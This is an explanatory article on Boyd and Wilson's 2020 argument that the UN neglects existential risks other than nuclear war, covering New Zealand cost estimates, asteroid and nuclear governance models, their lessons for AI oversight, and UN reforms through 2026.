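# Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson on the international governance of existential risks

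## Existential risk as a policy problem before 2020

Matt Boyd, a philosopher and health researcher, runs the New Zealand company Adapt Research. Nick Wilson is a professor of public health at the University of Otago, Wellington. In *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, a perspective article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) argued that the United Nations (UN) pays too little attention to threats to human survival other than nuclear war. Nuclear war made up over two thirds of the mentions of such threats they found in UN documents. Because many of the other threats need a global response, Boyd and Wilson wanted member states to press urgently for UN action on artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions, much as states already try to reduce the dangers from nuclear war and from near-Earth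 asteroids and comets.

Behind the paper lay several years of work, by them and by others, on why governments neglect risks of this size.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a disaster whose survivors can never rebuild. Existential risks are a subset of global catastrophic risks. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of 10% or more of the human population, or trillions of dollars of damage. The financial threshold is much easier to meet. Covid-19 met it but killed far less than 10% of the population.

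A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a research review, cites an estimate that it could kill more than two billion people, largely because smoke from burning cities would dim the sun and ruin harvests. Another modelling team expects less soot and a milder outcome. Even on the worse estimate, most of humanity would survive. An asteroid ten kilometres across, the size of the one that probably wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, is an existential risk because it might kill everyone, although some scholars think a few human populations would survive.

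The boundary between the two classes is uncertain. No event in the last few thousand years has killed more than a fifth of humanity, so nobody knows how large a loss civilisation could recover from.

### Why governments underinvest

*Existential Risk* (2017), a Global Priorities Project report on diplomacy and governance funded by Finland's foreign ministry, set out the problem for diplomats. It starts from the economic point that protection from an existential risk is a global public good, which benefits every country whether or not that country paid for it. If New Zealand, with about five million people, paid to remove a threat to the whole species, it would bear the entire cost, but fewer than one in a thousand of the people it protected would be New Zealanders. Each country therefore does better by waiting for another to pay, and too little gets done. Within a country, a government can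 tax people and provide the good itself, but no body has that power over states.

The incentive is weaker when one rich country can address a risk alone. The Project said that a single powerful actor might handle asteroid deflection, while addressing the risk of nuclear war requires most or all of the world's nations.

The problem is worse because most of the people who would benefit from humanity's survival are not yet born, so they have no vote or lobby. The present generation can keep the savings from doing nothing and leave the consequences to its successors. Politicians who fund prevention also get little credit when it succeeds because, as Boyd and Wilson (2018) pointed out in *Existential Risks*, it is often unclear whether anyone prevented a disaster that didn't happen.

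Another problem is that governments usually learn about hazards by suffering them, as when an earthquake destroys a city and the building code changes. They could not learn from human extinction this way. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argued mainly that this inability to learn is a stronger reason to act in advance against rare catastrophes than uncertainty about the odds. He also warned that precaution against one catastrophe can raise the chance of another. The Global Priorities Project's account of geoengineering contains an example. Particles in the upper atmosphere could cool an overheating planet, but if a war or a pandemic stopped the programme, temperatures would rise quickly.

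Ordinary psychology has the same effect. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an instance of it, and they respond poorly to differences in scale. In a 1992 experiment that the Project described, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The answers were $80, $78 and $88.

Cooperation is still possible. The Global Priorities Project pointed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which came into force in 1989. Nearly every state has ratified it, although it has no central enforcer and many of its benefits go to later generations. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because scientists had already measured the damage to the ozone layer when governments signed. There is no comparable damage to measure from a pathogen that nobody has built or a machine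 that nobody has yet lost control of.

### The 2017 proposals and the powers of the UN

The Project began with 107 proposals and, with help from more than 50 researchers and policymakers, narrowed them to three. One called for rules for research into reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, which no treaty had been designed to cover. Another called for international plans and exercises for pandemics caused by engineered pathogens, because existing exercises dealt mostly with natural outbreaks and mostly within one country or region. The third was to draw more attention to existential risk as a subject in its own right. The Project's survey of the leading dangers included AI, but none of the three proposals was specifically about it.

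The Project suggested several ways to draw attention to existential risk. The UN General Assembly could pass a resolution recognising the possibility of human extinction. Research institutes, governments and UN bodies could commission reports, and colleges that train diplomats and security officials could add a day on the subject. A High Commissioner for Future Generations could represent people not yet born, though this idea had stalled after the UN Secretary-General's office considered it in 2013. The most ambitious proposal was a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction, which might start as a small team inside the UN's disaster-risk or humanitarian office. The Project also considered making it a crime against humanity to recklessly expose the species to extinction, but decided not to recommend this because it would require amending the statute of the International Criminal Court, which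 several key states have never ratified.

It acknowledged that these steps might achieve little. A resolution would probably not change what states do, though negotiators could cite it later. A weak office might lead other agencies to conclude that the problem was no longer their responsibility. Large reductions in risk might also happen without the UN. The main argument for trying anyway was that international action can take decades. Experts recognised climate change as a serious risk in the 1950s, but the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was not established until 1988, and the Paris Agreement was not adopted until 2015.

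What the UN can require of a state depends on which part of it is acting. Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, can discuss almost anything, but its resolutions to states are recommendations. It can bind members only on the organisation's internal affairs, chiefly the budget and each country's share of it. The Security Council can impose obligations on all members, including sanctions, and can authorise force, chiefly where it finds a threat to international peace. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision. The Global Priorities Project also thought it debatable whether a mandate for peace and security covers humanity's survival. The Secretariat, the Secretary-General's staff, can study problems, issue reports and warnings, and convene meetings, and the Secretary-General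 can bring a danger before the Council, but neither can order a government to do anything. A new treaty binds only the states that agree to join it, so in most cases action at the UN depends on governments persuading one another.

### What New Zealand might spend

Boyd and Wilson's 2018 article in the New Zealand journal *Policy Quarterly* considered what the future is worth, a question on which a government needs its own view if it hopes to persuade others. They estimated how many years of life in New Zealand an existential catastrophe would destroy, and used that figure to estimate how much the country could sensibly pay to avoid one.

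They assumed a steady population of six million from 2040 and looked 1,000 years ahead. They also discounted the future at 1% a year, so that a year of life a century from now counts for about 37% of a year today. On those terms the people already alive have 70 million life-years ahead of them and New Zealanders not yet born have 515 million, which makes 585 million in all. (The living account for 12% of that total; the article prints 14%.) Next they valued each life-year at about NZ$45,000, roughly the country's output per person, and supposed a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming year:

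585 million × NZ$45,000 × 0.001 ≈ NZ$26 billion

They concluded that it would be rational for New Zealand to spend up to that sum to eliminate the risk, though cooperating with other countries could make the cost far smaller.

The authors used the 0.1% figure as an illustration. An annual risk of that size comes to a little under 10% over a century, which they thought might be unrealistically low, since some published guesses for the 21st century ran to 25% or more. Those guesses are also uncertain. The sum is the most that would be justified for removing the risk completely, and a programme that removed a tenth of the risk would justify a tenth of the money.

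The ethical assumptions matter as much as the odds. Boyd and Wilson also calculated the life-years with a 3% discount rate, which they called probably unreasonably high. The NZ$26 billion figure is the only one they calculated in money, but the same multiplication gives the others.

| Whose life-years count | Discounted at 1% a year | Discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 70 million (NZ$3.2 billion) | 53 million (NZ$2.4 billion) |
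| Everyone over the next 1,000 years | 585 million (NZ$26 billion) | 186 million (NZ$8.4 billion) |

The justified spending varies by a factor of eleven, from NZ$2.4 billion to NZ$26 billion, on the same evidence about the danger. Boyd and Wilson stressed that even the smallest figure is large, so someone who cares only about New Zealanders now living still has reason to pay. But a finance ministry has to budget for a single figure, and it cannot use scientific findings to decide which one to choose.

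Boyd and Wilson did not think philosophical arguments settled the matter either. One argument for giving future people full weight is that a policy that will predictably kill people in 300 years seems wrong whoever they turn out to be. Another is that it would be unfair to count people for less because of when they are born, since nobody chooses that. On the other hand, we forgive a woman who spends $100,000 on an operation for her sister when the same money could have saved 1,000 starving children. If closeness in family may count, perhaps closeness in time may too. But if concern may fade with distance into the future, it may presumably also fade with distance into the past, yet New Zealand pays settlements today for breaches of a treaty signed in 1840. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued for vast spending on the assumption that it makes no difference when a life is lived. Boyd and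 Wilson accepted that future lives matter but thought the claim that they matter equally needed testing with the public.

Boyd and Wilson's main recommendation was to find out what New Zealanders value and why, through interviews, citizens' juries, surveys and hui (Māori assemblies). They insisted that the exercise establish Māori views. They recommended consultation because several moral positions are defensible, choosing among them commits public money, and officials, even with good evidence, have no authority to decide moral questions for the public. They also had a practical reason, which was that people accept sacrifices more readily after being consulted.

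If people cannot feel the difference between 2,000 and 200,000 birds, as the experiment suggests, their first reactions are a poor guide to the worth of 515 million life-years. Wiener also observed that experts tend to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern. Boyd and Wilson would presumably answer that they asked for reasoned deliberation, not just a poll. *Democratising Risk*, a later critique of the field, also favours deliberative democratic processes, arguing that the moral assumptions behind much existential-risk research do not represent what most people prefer.

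So far, New Zealand has had something closer to a poll. In *Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks*, Kerr, Boyd and Wilson (2025) reported that 66% of 1,012 adults surveyed in 2024 supported specific government plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. This finding is useful to a minister, but the published summary gives no result on how much future lives should count, which was the question in 2018.

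### Rapid advances in AI

In February 2020, Boyd and Wilson (2020) suggested in *Catastrophic Risk from Rapid Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, also published in *Policy Quarterly*, that New Zealand take a first step by spending perhaps 0.01% of its gross domestic product on analysing the threats from AI and other potential catastrophes. This would be about $25 million in the first year, or about a thousandth of the NZ$26 billion ceiling.

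Their evidence of rapid progress was of its time: DeepMind's systems for strategy games and for predicting the shapes of proteins, a text generator that OpenAI had judged too dangerous to release in full, and convincing fake video. New Zealand agencies had begun work on biased algorithms, on jobs and on harmful online content. The article identified six further risks that still seemed to lack an adequate policy response:

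- the erosion of democracy, as synthetic media and targeted content make it hard to know what is true
- a slide into totalitarianism through surveillance
- violence, from autonomous weapons or from cyberattacks on infrastructure
- AI in combination with other dangers, such as engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons
- artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with human-level ability across tasks, whose goals might not match human wellbeing
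- risks that nobody has yet identified

Boyd and Wilson worried more about autonomous weapons reacting to one another than about someone giving a malicious order. In 2010 trading algorithms wiped 9% off the Dow Jones share index within half an hour, and a similar cascade among armed drones could be catastrophic. They called artificial general intelligence a not particularly pressing concern, though they cited a survey that gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. They wanted policymakers to set a timetable for starting to think about it and agree on signals that would bring the date forward.

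Boyd and Wilson mainly asked for a specialist unit within government, because it was unclear who in Wellington was responsible for anticipating such problems. The unit could sit in the prime minister's department, the foreign ministry or the business ministry, with some independence and a staff of AI engineers, biotechnologists, historians and ethicists. It would follow the research, run table-top exercises to expose gaps in the law, and send staff on secondment to institutes abroad. Boyd and Wilson wanted it to rank AI against other catastrophic risks instead of treating it alone. This thinking led them to propose a parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks in 2021.

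Boyd and Wilson stated that a national unit could not contain the danger by itself. They urged New Zealand's diplomats to join the international panel on AI that Canada and France were setting up, modelled on the climate panel, and to build on the Christchurch Call, the country's own 2019 initiative against harmful online content. They also acknowledged that global control might require intrusive surveillance to detect dangerous military or biological uses of AI, though they had already listed surveillance as a threat.

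## What the 2020 paper counted at the UN and what it asked for

If no country can contain these dangers by itself, it matters whether countries discuss them at the UN, where nearly all of them have a seat. Boyd and Wilson looked for such discussion in the UN Digital Library, the UN's online catalogue of its documents. They described the search as systematic in a summary for Adapt Research. They counted 97 mentions of existential risks, and 67 of these (69%) concerned nuclear war. That left 30 for every other risk and for existential risk as a category. Boyd and Wilson called these other mentions scant and inferred that the UN was giving the risks too little attention. (This account of the paper relies on its abstract and on the authors' own summaries.)

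### Mentions and attention

The 69% figure does little to support that inference, because it measures nuclear war's share of the mentions, not how often each risk was mentioned. If mentions of other risks rose from 30 to 90, nuclear war's share would fall to 43% even if it were mentioned just as often as before. If mentions of nuclear war and of other risks were both ten times higher, the share would still be 69%, but 300 mentions of other risks would be harder to call scant.

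The small total is better evidence, because 97 mentions is very few for a library that holds decades of resolutions, reports and speeches. But the total also suggests that the search picked up only one way of talking about danger. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, dealt with atomic energy, and UN bodies have since produced thousands of documents on nuclear weapons. The 67 mentions cannot cover all of that work. They are presumably the places where someone described nuclear war as a threat to human survival.

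The count could also miss UN work on other dangers, since diplomats could work on them for years without calling anything existential. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975. In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity made a non-binding agreement to hold off on geoengineering that might harm biodiversity, apart from small experiments.

Some officials have a reason to avoid the language of extinction. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people involved in policy on AI or biotechnology, some of them at the UN. One said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and that "tail end risk mitigation" might be closer to the concepts they already use. A search for extinction terms would miss a report that used only phrases like that.

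The same interviews also partly support Boyd and Wilson. A civil servant at an intergovernmental organisation told Nathan and Hyams that the World Bank and the World Health Organization have no incentive to look at risk. Their staff respond to mandates from member states, to the day's news and to rival agencies that want a bigger budget. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they are evidence of neglect that does not depend on which words the UN uses.

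A low count might also mean that the work happens elsewhere. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Kemp and Rhodes, 2020) mapped the institutions and agreements that deal with each risk and found that, for some risks, most of the activity is outside intergovernmental bodies.

Counting mentions does not measure action either. In their 2021 article on anticipatory governance, Boyd and Wilson made a similar count on the website of the Welsh future generations commissioner and found three documents containing "catastrophic" and none containing "existential". Yet the commissioner has statutory powers to represent people who are not yet born, which few countries have given anyone. Boyd and Wilson could fairly answer that the commissioner's main report was about climate, jobs and transport, which would not help much against an engineered pathogen. Conversely, a much-discussed risk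 can get only part of the attention it needs. Their example was that governments pursue nuclear disarmament but do not plan for nuclear winter.

In their 2021 article, Boyd and Wilson criticised the Sendai Framework, the UN's main agreement on reducing disaster risk, for ignoring global catastrophic and existential risks. This omission is probably better evidence than a low count across a whole library, because the framework is the one document where the subject plainly belongs. The count supports the narrower claim that people writing for the UN seldom described anything except nuclear war as a threat to human survival.

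### Comparison with Toby Ord's estimates

Whether a risk gets too little attention depends partly on how much it deserves. A rough way to judge this is to compare the number of mentions with estimates of the risk's probability. This comparison is not in the 2020 paper's abstract or its authors' summaries. The estimates used here come from *The Precipice* (2020), in which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave his personal view of the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years.

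| Risk | Ord's estimate | Compared with nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | 100 times |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | about 33 times |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | the same |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | a tenth |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | a thousandth |

Ord put the total existential risk from all sources at 1 in 6. That figure includes outcomes other than extinction, and Boyd has admitted to blurring the distinction. Nuclear war accounts for well under 1% of Ord's total, but 69% of the mentions the paper counted.

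A second mismatch, between supervolcanoes and asteroids, appears further down the table. 80,000 Hours pointed out in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* that the estimated chance of a civilisation-threatening catastrophe is about 100 times higher for supervolcanoes than for asteroids and comets combined. But there is a UN-endorsed warning system for asteroids and nothing like it for supervolcanoes.

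These numbers are imprecise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning not to treat them as objective or precise, and his explanation that they were meant to show the right order of magnitude. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed the methods behind 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard (unrelated to the 67 UN mentions) and found no single best method. The problem is worst for AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction caused by AI is too unlike any past event for anyone to infer its odds from experience, so estimates of it lack the justification that policymaking requires.

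The mismatch would remain even if Ord's estimates were somewhat wrong. If his figure for AI were ten times too high, AI would still be ten times as dangerous as nuclear war, though the two would be equally dangerous if his nuclear figure were also ten times too low. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen since 2020 because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

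Ord's table also leaves out much of what diplomats reasonably fear, including any nuclear war from which humanity could recover. So although the comparison suggests that AI and engineered pathogens deserved far more attention than they got, it does not suggest that nuclear war deserved less.

### The request to member states

Boyd and Wilson asked UN member states to "urgently advocate for appropriate action at the UN" on threats such as AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruption. If UN staff mostly follow mandates from member states, as the civil servant in the interviews said, those states are the right ones to ask.

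The paper's request is general. The abstract contains no proposal for a new treaty, a budget or a particular body to assess or coordinate work on these risks. The idea of a UN office for existential risk came from the Global Priorities Project in 2017, and the parliamentary commissioner that Boyd and Wilson proposed in 2021 was for New Zealand. In 2021, they cited the 2020 paper for the point that no global legal regime in force reflects the gravity of extreme risks.

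Appropriate action would differ among the four threats. People choose to build AI systems, edit genomes and spray particles into the upper atmosphere, so rules could in principle restrict these activities. Rules can't prevent a supervolcano from erupting, so action there would mean watching for signs of an eruption and planning how to feed people after failed harvests. The last eruption big enough to affect harvests worldwide was Tambora in 1815, as The Economist (2020) noted in *Politicians ignore far-out risks*. That long gap may explain why governments have given supervolcanoes so little thought.

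Advocacy by a member state can also fail. In March 2019 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to commission an assessment of geoengineering and how to govern it, which was close to what Boyd and Wilson would recommend a year later. Although the proposal asked only for a study, Switzerland withdrew it after the United States, Saudi Arabia and others objected.

### The asteroid model

The two systems that Boyd and Wilson held up as models, for near-Earth objects and for nuclear war, have little in common.

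The asteroid system grew out of more than a decade of expert work in the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. In February 2013, while the committee's scientific subcommittee was meeting in Vienna, a meteor about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast injured about 1,500 people, many of them hit by flying glass. That December the General Assembly welcomed the committee's recommendations to set up two groups, and both began work in 2014.

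The International Asteroid Warning Network assesses the threat. Its members are observatories, space agencies and research centres, which pool their sightings, calculate orbits and work out the chance of an impact. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group coordinates space agencies, which study how to deflect an asteroid and who could fly the mission. Neither group can order a launch, so that decision stays with governments.

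The groups agreed in advance on what should set them in motion:

- The network issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth.
- Countries should start preparing on the ground when an object larger than about 20 metres has more than a 10% chance of hitting within 20 years.
- The advisory group starts planning missions when an object larger than about 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting within 50 years.

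Asteroid 2024 YR4 is an example of these rules in use. Astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. They thought it was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. By late January 2025 the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, and on 29 January the network issued a warning. Because the asteroid might be larger than 50 metres, the advisory group discussed it in Vienna in early February and decided to wait for more observations before recommending anything. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, well below the 10% at which countries should start preparing on the ground, and within a week it had fallen to about 0.004%.

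It is normal for an estimated impact probability to rise and then collapse. Early sightings fix an orbit only roughly, so on the date in question the asteroid could be anywhere along a very long line, of which Earth covers a tiny part. Each new sighting shortens the line, so while Earth is still on it, Earth covers a larger part and the probability rises. Once Earth is no longer on the line, the probability drops to almost nothing. This is why the public saw the probability more than double in three weeks and then collapse. The agencies had settled the thresholds years earlier, so nobody had to argue during those weeks about when to warn or whose job it was.

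The advisory group can also plan around a working technology for changing an asteroid's orbit. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened the time it takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 never threatened humanity as a whole. But small asteroids are far more common than large ones, so the system gets practice on local dangers before it must handle a global one.

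### The nuclear model

Nuclear weapons are difficult to control because governments want them. The main treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, has been in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five official nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament.

A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. If the amounts do not match and the state has no good explanation, the agency's board can report the state to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto any response.

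The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva is the standing forum for new treaties. Its 65 members decide by consensus and have not negotiated a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

The UN's attention to nuclear weapons has had mixed results. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the non-proliferation treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but most of the reduction came from decisions in Washington and Moscow and agreements between them. This is awkward for Boyd and Wilson, because much of the progress on the risk mentioned most at the UN happened outside it.

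### What carries over to AI

Space agencies all calculate the probability of an asteroid impact from the same accepted physics, and new sightings settle any doubt. There is no equivalent method for AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article, cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is a large minority, but no observation next month will settle whether they are right. A rule that depended on the probability of disaster would be useless if nobody could agree whether the probability was 10% or close to zero. An AI threshold would need to depend on something people can measure, such as the computing power used to train a system, or how much the system helps a novice in a controlled test of dangerous biology.

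Someone also has to be able to take the measurement. Anyone with a good enough telescope can look at an asteroid, and astronomers share what they see because nobody profits from an impact. The company that built an AI system holds most of the evidence about it. If the company reports a dangerous ability, it may show rivals what is possible, and if it stops work, they may overtake it.

The nuclear system deals with this kind of mistrust through inspection, but nuclear material is easier to track than AI models. Uranium and plutonium are physical, detectable and hard to produce, whereas a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy. The specialised chips that train and run the models are the closest thing to nuclear material, since they can at least be counted and few companies can make them.

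Nuclear energy, like AI, was commercially valuable, and states accepted inspectors partly in exchange for help with it. Some researchers have looked to this bargain as a model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a work on whether AI could be governed globally under a dual mandate like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes nuclear energy and polices it. But the nuclear bargain mainly restrained the countries that were behind. With AI, the leading developers are the most likely to build something that nobody can control, and they would gain the least from an offer of access to technology.

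The asteroid system's division of labour is easier to copy. One group assesses the danger, another works out the options, governments decide, and everyone knows beforehand what will trigger the next step. The General Assembly has since created a scientific panel to do some of this assessment for AI. Agreeing on triggers would be much harder, because each one could cause a company or a country to lose its lead.

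### Reception

Boyd and Wilson's article appeared on 20 July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. They opened their own summary of it by quoting a complaint in *The Economist* of 27 June that governments "routinely ignore seemingly far-out risks".

Virologists had warned for decades about a disease like Covid-19, but very few countries had practical plans, the equipment for them and officials able to carry them out. *The Economist* pointed out that governments are at least familiar with pandemics, and asked how they would manage with a kind of disaster they had never seen. Its main example was a giant solar storm, which could leave large parts of the planet without reliable electricity for months or years. Some put the chance of one this century at more than 50%. *The Economist* thought that even if the chance was lower, it was still higher than the chance that a national leader would know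 whose job in the government it was to think about it.

The Covid-19 pandemic made it easier to believe that governments neglect expert warnings. It supported the paper's particular concerns less strongly, because it was a familiar type of danger and did not threaten human survival.

The paper did well among specialists. The Society for Risk Analysis's *Best Paper & Reviewer Awards* page lists it as one of the journal's four best papers of 2020. The editorial staff choose the papers they think have had the most significant impact on the theory or practice of risk analysis. But Boyd and Wilson had been writing for governments, and Boyd suspected that opinion of this kind had helped to move the UN. He wrote in 2021 that it does not matter whether a paper gets 100 citations, but it matters very much whether a good summary of the research persuades a minister with the power to act.

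## Catastrophic risk at the UN from 2021 to 2026

In September 2021, fourteen months after Boyd and Wilson's paper appeared, UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed much of the same subject in *Our Common Agenda*, a report on reforming the organisation. He warned member states of "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks" on several fronts at once. He wanted these risks to be better defined but thought governments should act without waiting for the definitions.

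Guterres also argued that preparations should not depend on guessing the next crisis, which could be another pandemic, a war, a biological attack, a cyberattack on infrastructure, a nuclear event, a fast-moving environmental disaster or technology that escapes ethical and legal control. Boyd and Wilson had found that nuclear war dominated this kind of discussion at the UN, whereas a nuclear event was one of Guterres's seven examples. But he also called large-scale disinformation an existential risk to humanity, a much looser use of the term than theirs. If someone repeated their count today, remarks like that would raise the total without showing more concern about extinction.

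He made five proposals that bear on catastrophic risk:

- a Futures Lab, to join up the UN's work on forecasting and planning
- a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report, every five years
- a Special Envoy for Future Generations, to represent the people expected to be born over the coming century
- a new purpose for the Trusteeship Council, which once supervised territories on their way to self-government and has been inactive since 1994, as a forum acting for future generations
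- an Emergency Platform, which would start automatically in any sufficiently large global crisis and bring together governments, international lenders, companies and scientists

What happened to these proposals depended mostly on what each one required. Guterres could start the lab and the report with his own staff, but the envoy needed money, and the Trusteeship Council and the Emergency Platform needed the agreement of member states.

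### The Pact for the Future

Guterres developed his ideas in 11 policy briefs between March and September 2023. The first two covered future generations and the Emergency Platform, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Pact for the Future From Adoption to Implementation*. Governments then negotiated their response, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future, Global Digital Compact and Declaration on Future Generations*, and adopted it at a summit on 22 September 2024.

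The Pact for the Future opens with a warning of "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". The first draft, from January 2024 (United Nations, *Pact for the Future*), had only "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", so the negotiators made the warning firmer. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Russia objected that governments had not agreed the text by consensus and proposed an amendment. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider the amendment, then adopted the Pact without a vote. The UN counts 363 commitments in the Pact, 261 of them for member states (United Nations, *About the Pact*). The Pact is a General Assembly resolution, so it does not legally bind them.

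Governments dropped the Emergency Platform during the negotiations. In Action 54 of the Pact, they asked the Secretary-General only to "consider approaches" to "complex global shocks", within his existing authority and without duplicating the work of other UN bodies. They also specified that an armed conflict is not a complex global shock by itself, though its effects might amount to one. The wording suggests that many governments disliked the idea of an automatic trigger, which would have let the UN begin a response without first asking them. In *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024), published just before the summit, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, listed triggers and authority, money, and the state of international relations as problems that any agreement would leave open.

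UN staff have since done some preparatory work. The United Nations' *Action 54(a)* progress page lists an internal task team and a short paper mapping existing arrangements, both due by mid-2025, and a consultation with member states planned for the end of that year. Even the original platform would have done little about extinction, because it was meant to respond to a crisis that had already begun.

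The proposal for an envoy got further. In the Declaration on Future Generations, an annex to the Pact, governments took note of the idea without endorsing it. On 7 October 2024 Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, announced in Hamburg that Guterres would create the post, according to *One Big Step Closer to a UN Special Envoy on Future Generations*, by campaigners at the World Federalist Movement-Institute for Global Policy. Officials wrote the terms of reference and a budget. But the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)* progress page lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" because of the UN's finances and UN80, the reform programme that Guterres launched in 2025. To mark an anniversary of the Declaration, campaigners called for an appointment within the year in the School of International Futures' *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*. If Guterres does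 not fill the post before his term ends on 31 December 2026, the decision will pass to his successor.

None of the Pact's 56 actions is about the Trusteeship Council. The UN Charter defines the Council's role, so fully changing that role would probably need a Charter amendment, which two thirds of member states must ratify, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

Guterres carried out the two proposals that were within his own power. The UN now has a Futures Lab, which mainly helps UN staff and governments with foresight methods. In 2025 the UN published a Global Risk Report based on a survey of more than 1,100 people in 136 countries. Guterres had described a more ambitious report in 2021, one drawing on "the best thinkers and data". A survey shows which dangers people worry about, and they may well worry least about those that nobody has experienced.

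This outcome fits what officials told Nathan and Hyams in interviews about the UN's dependence on mandates from member states. Nathan and Hyams still saw value in governing global catastrophic risks as a single problem, and in reforms below the level of national government, which do not require 193 states to agree.

### Whether the 2020 paper had any influence

Boyd thought researchers deserved some credit for Guterres's report. He suggested in 2021 that the views of many people who study risk, including the editors who had honoured the paper, had finally put enough pressure on the UN, with the help of a sympathetic Secretary-General. The paper was one small part of that body of opinion.

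There is no sign that the paper itself made a difference. Guterres's staff published *Acknowledgments and selected references*, a list of the written contributions and other works behind *Our Common Agenda*. The list does not include Boyd and Wilson, but it does include Ord's *The Precipice* and a 2020 report on global institutions from the New Zealand Centre for Global Studies. The UN describes the list as incomplete, so the omission proves little, but the list does show that the Secretary-General's office had other sources for the same ideas.

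Several other factors contributed. The Covid-19 pandemic had shown how badly governments cooperate in an emergency, and Guterres returned to it throughout the report. He was also responding to member states, which had promised to be prepared for future crises and asked him for recommendations in a September 2020 declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary. More than 1.5 million people had taken part in a UN survey for the anniversary. Researchers at institutes that study existential risk had been talking to UN officials for at least five years, and Guterres's team consulted Ord as an outside expert.

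Boyd's broad claim is plausible, since the UN was listening to people who study these risks. But most of these pressures began before the paper appeared, and Guterres would probably have written much the same report without it.

### Disasters and the effects of nuclear war

The UN's disaster risk office is responsible for the Sendai Framework, which Boyd and Wilson had criticised for ignoring global catastrophes. In 2023 the office and the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, published a briefing, *Hazards with Escalation Potential*. It covers which of the roughly 300 hazards in their joint catalogue could grow into a global or existential catastrophe, and what might cause them to. The framework has not changed and runs until 2030.

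In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) criticised gaps in the UN's revised hazard profiles of 2025. The profiles cover asteroid impacts and large volcanic eruptions but leave out nuclear war, although armed conflict appears elsewhere in them. They also omit food system failures, despite the historical link between great eruptions and famine. Boyd and Wilson also criticised the Pact for acknowledging existential risks without having a developed means of acting on them.

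In its 2025 global assessment, the disaster office acknowledged part of the problem when it criticised the failure to account for events expected once in 100 or even 1,000 years. If the chance is the same every year, a 1-in-100-year event has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. Yet the assessment's own figures leave out some large disasters. Earthquakes, floods, storms, droughts and heatwaves make up 95% of recorded economic losses only because the records exclude pandemics.

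The UN has been more decisive about nuclear war. In late 2024 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel to carry out the first UN study of nuclear war's effects since the 1980s. The Secretary-General appointed 21 experts in 2025, and they are due to report in 2027. They are to study the physical and social consequences, including nuclear winter, at every scale from local to planetary and over periods from days to decades.

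Ireland and New Zealand led the resolution, so Boyd and Wilson's own government took the kind of action they had asked of member states. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it in committee, but they have no veto in the General Assembly. Switzerland had taken its failed proposal for a study of geoengineering to the UN Environment Assembly, which normally decides by consensus, so a few objectors could stop it. The choice of forum may matter as much as the strength of the case when a government wants the UN to study a neglected risk.

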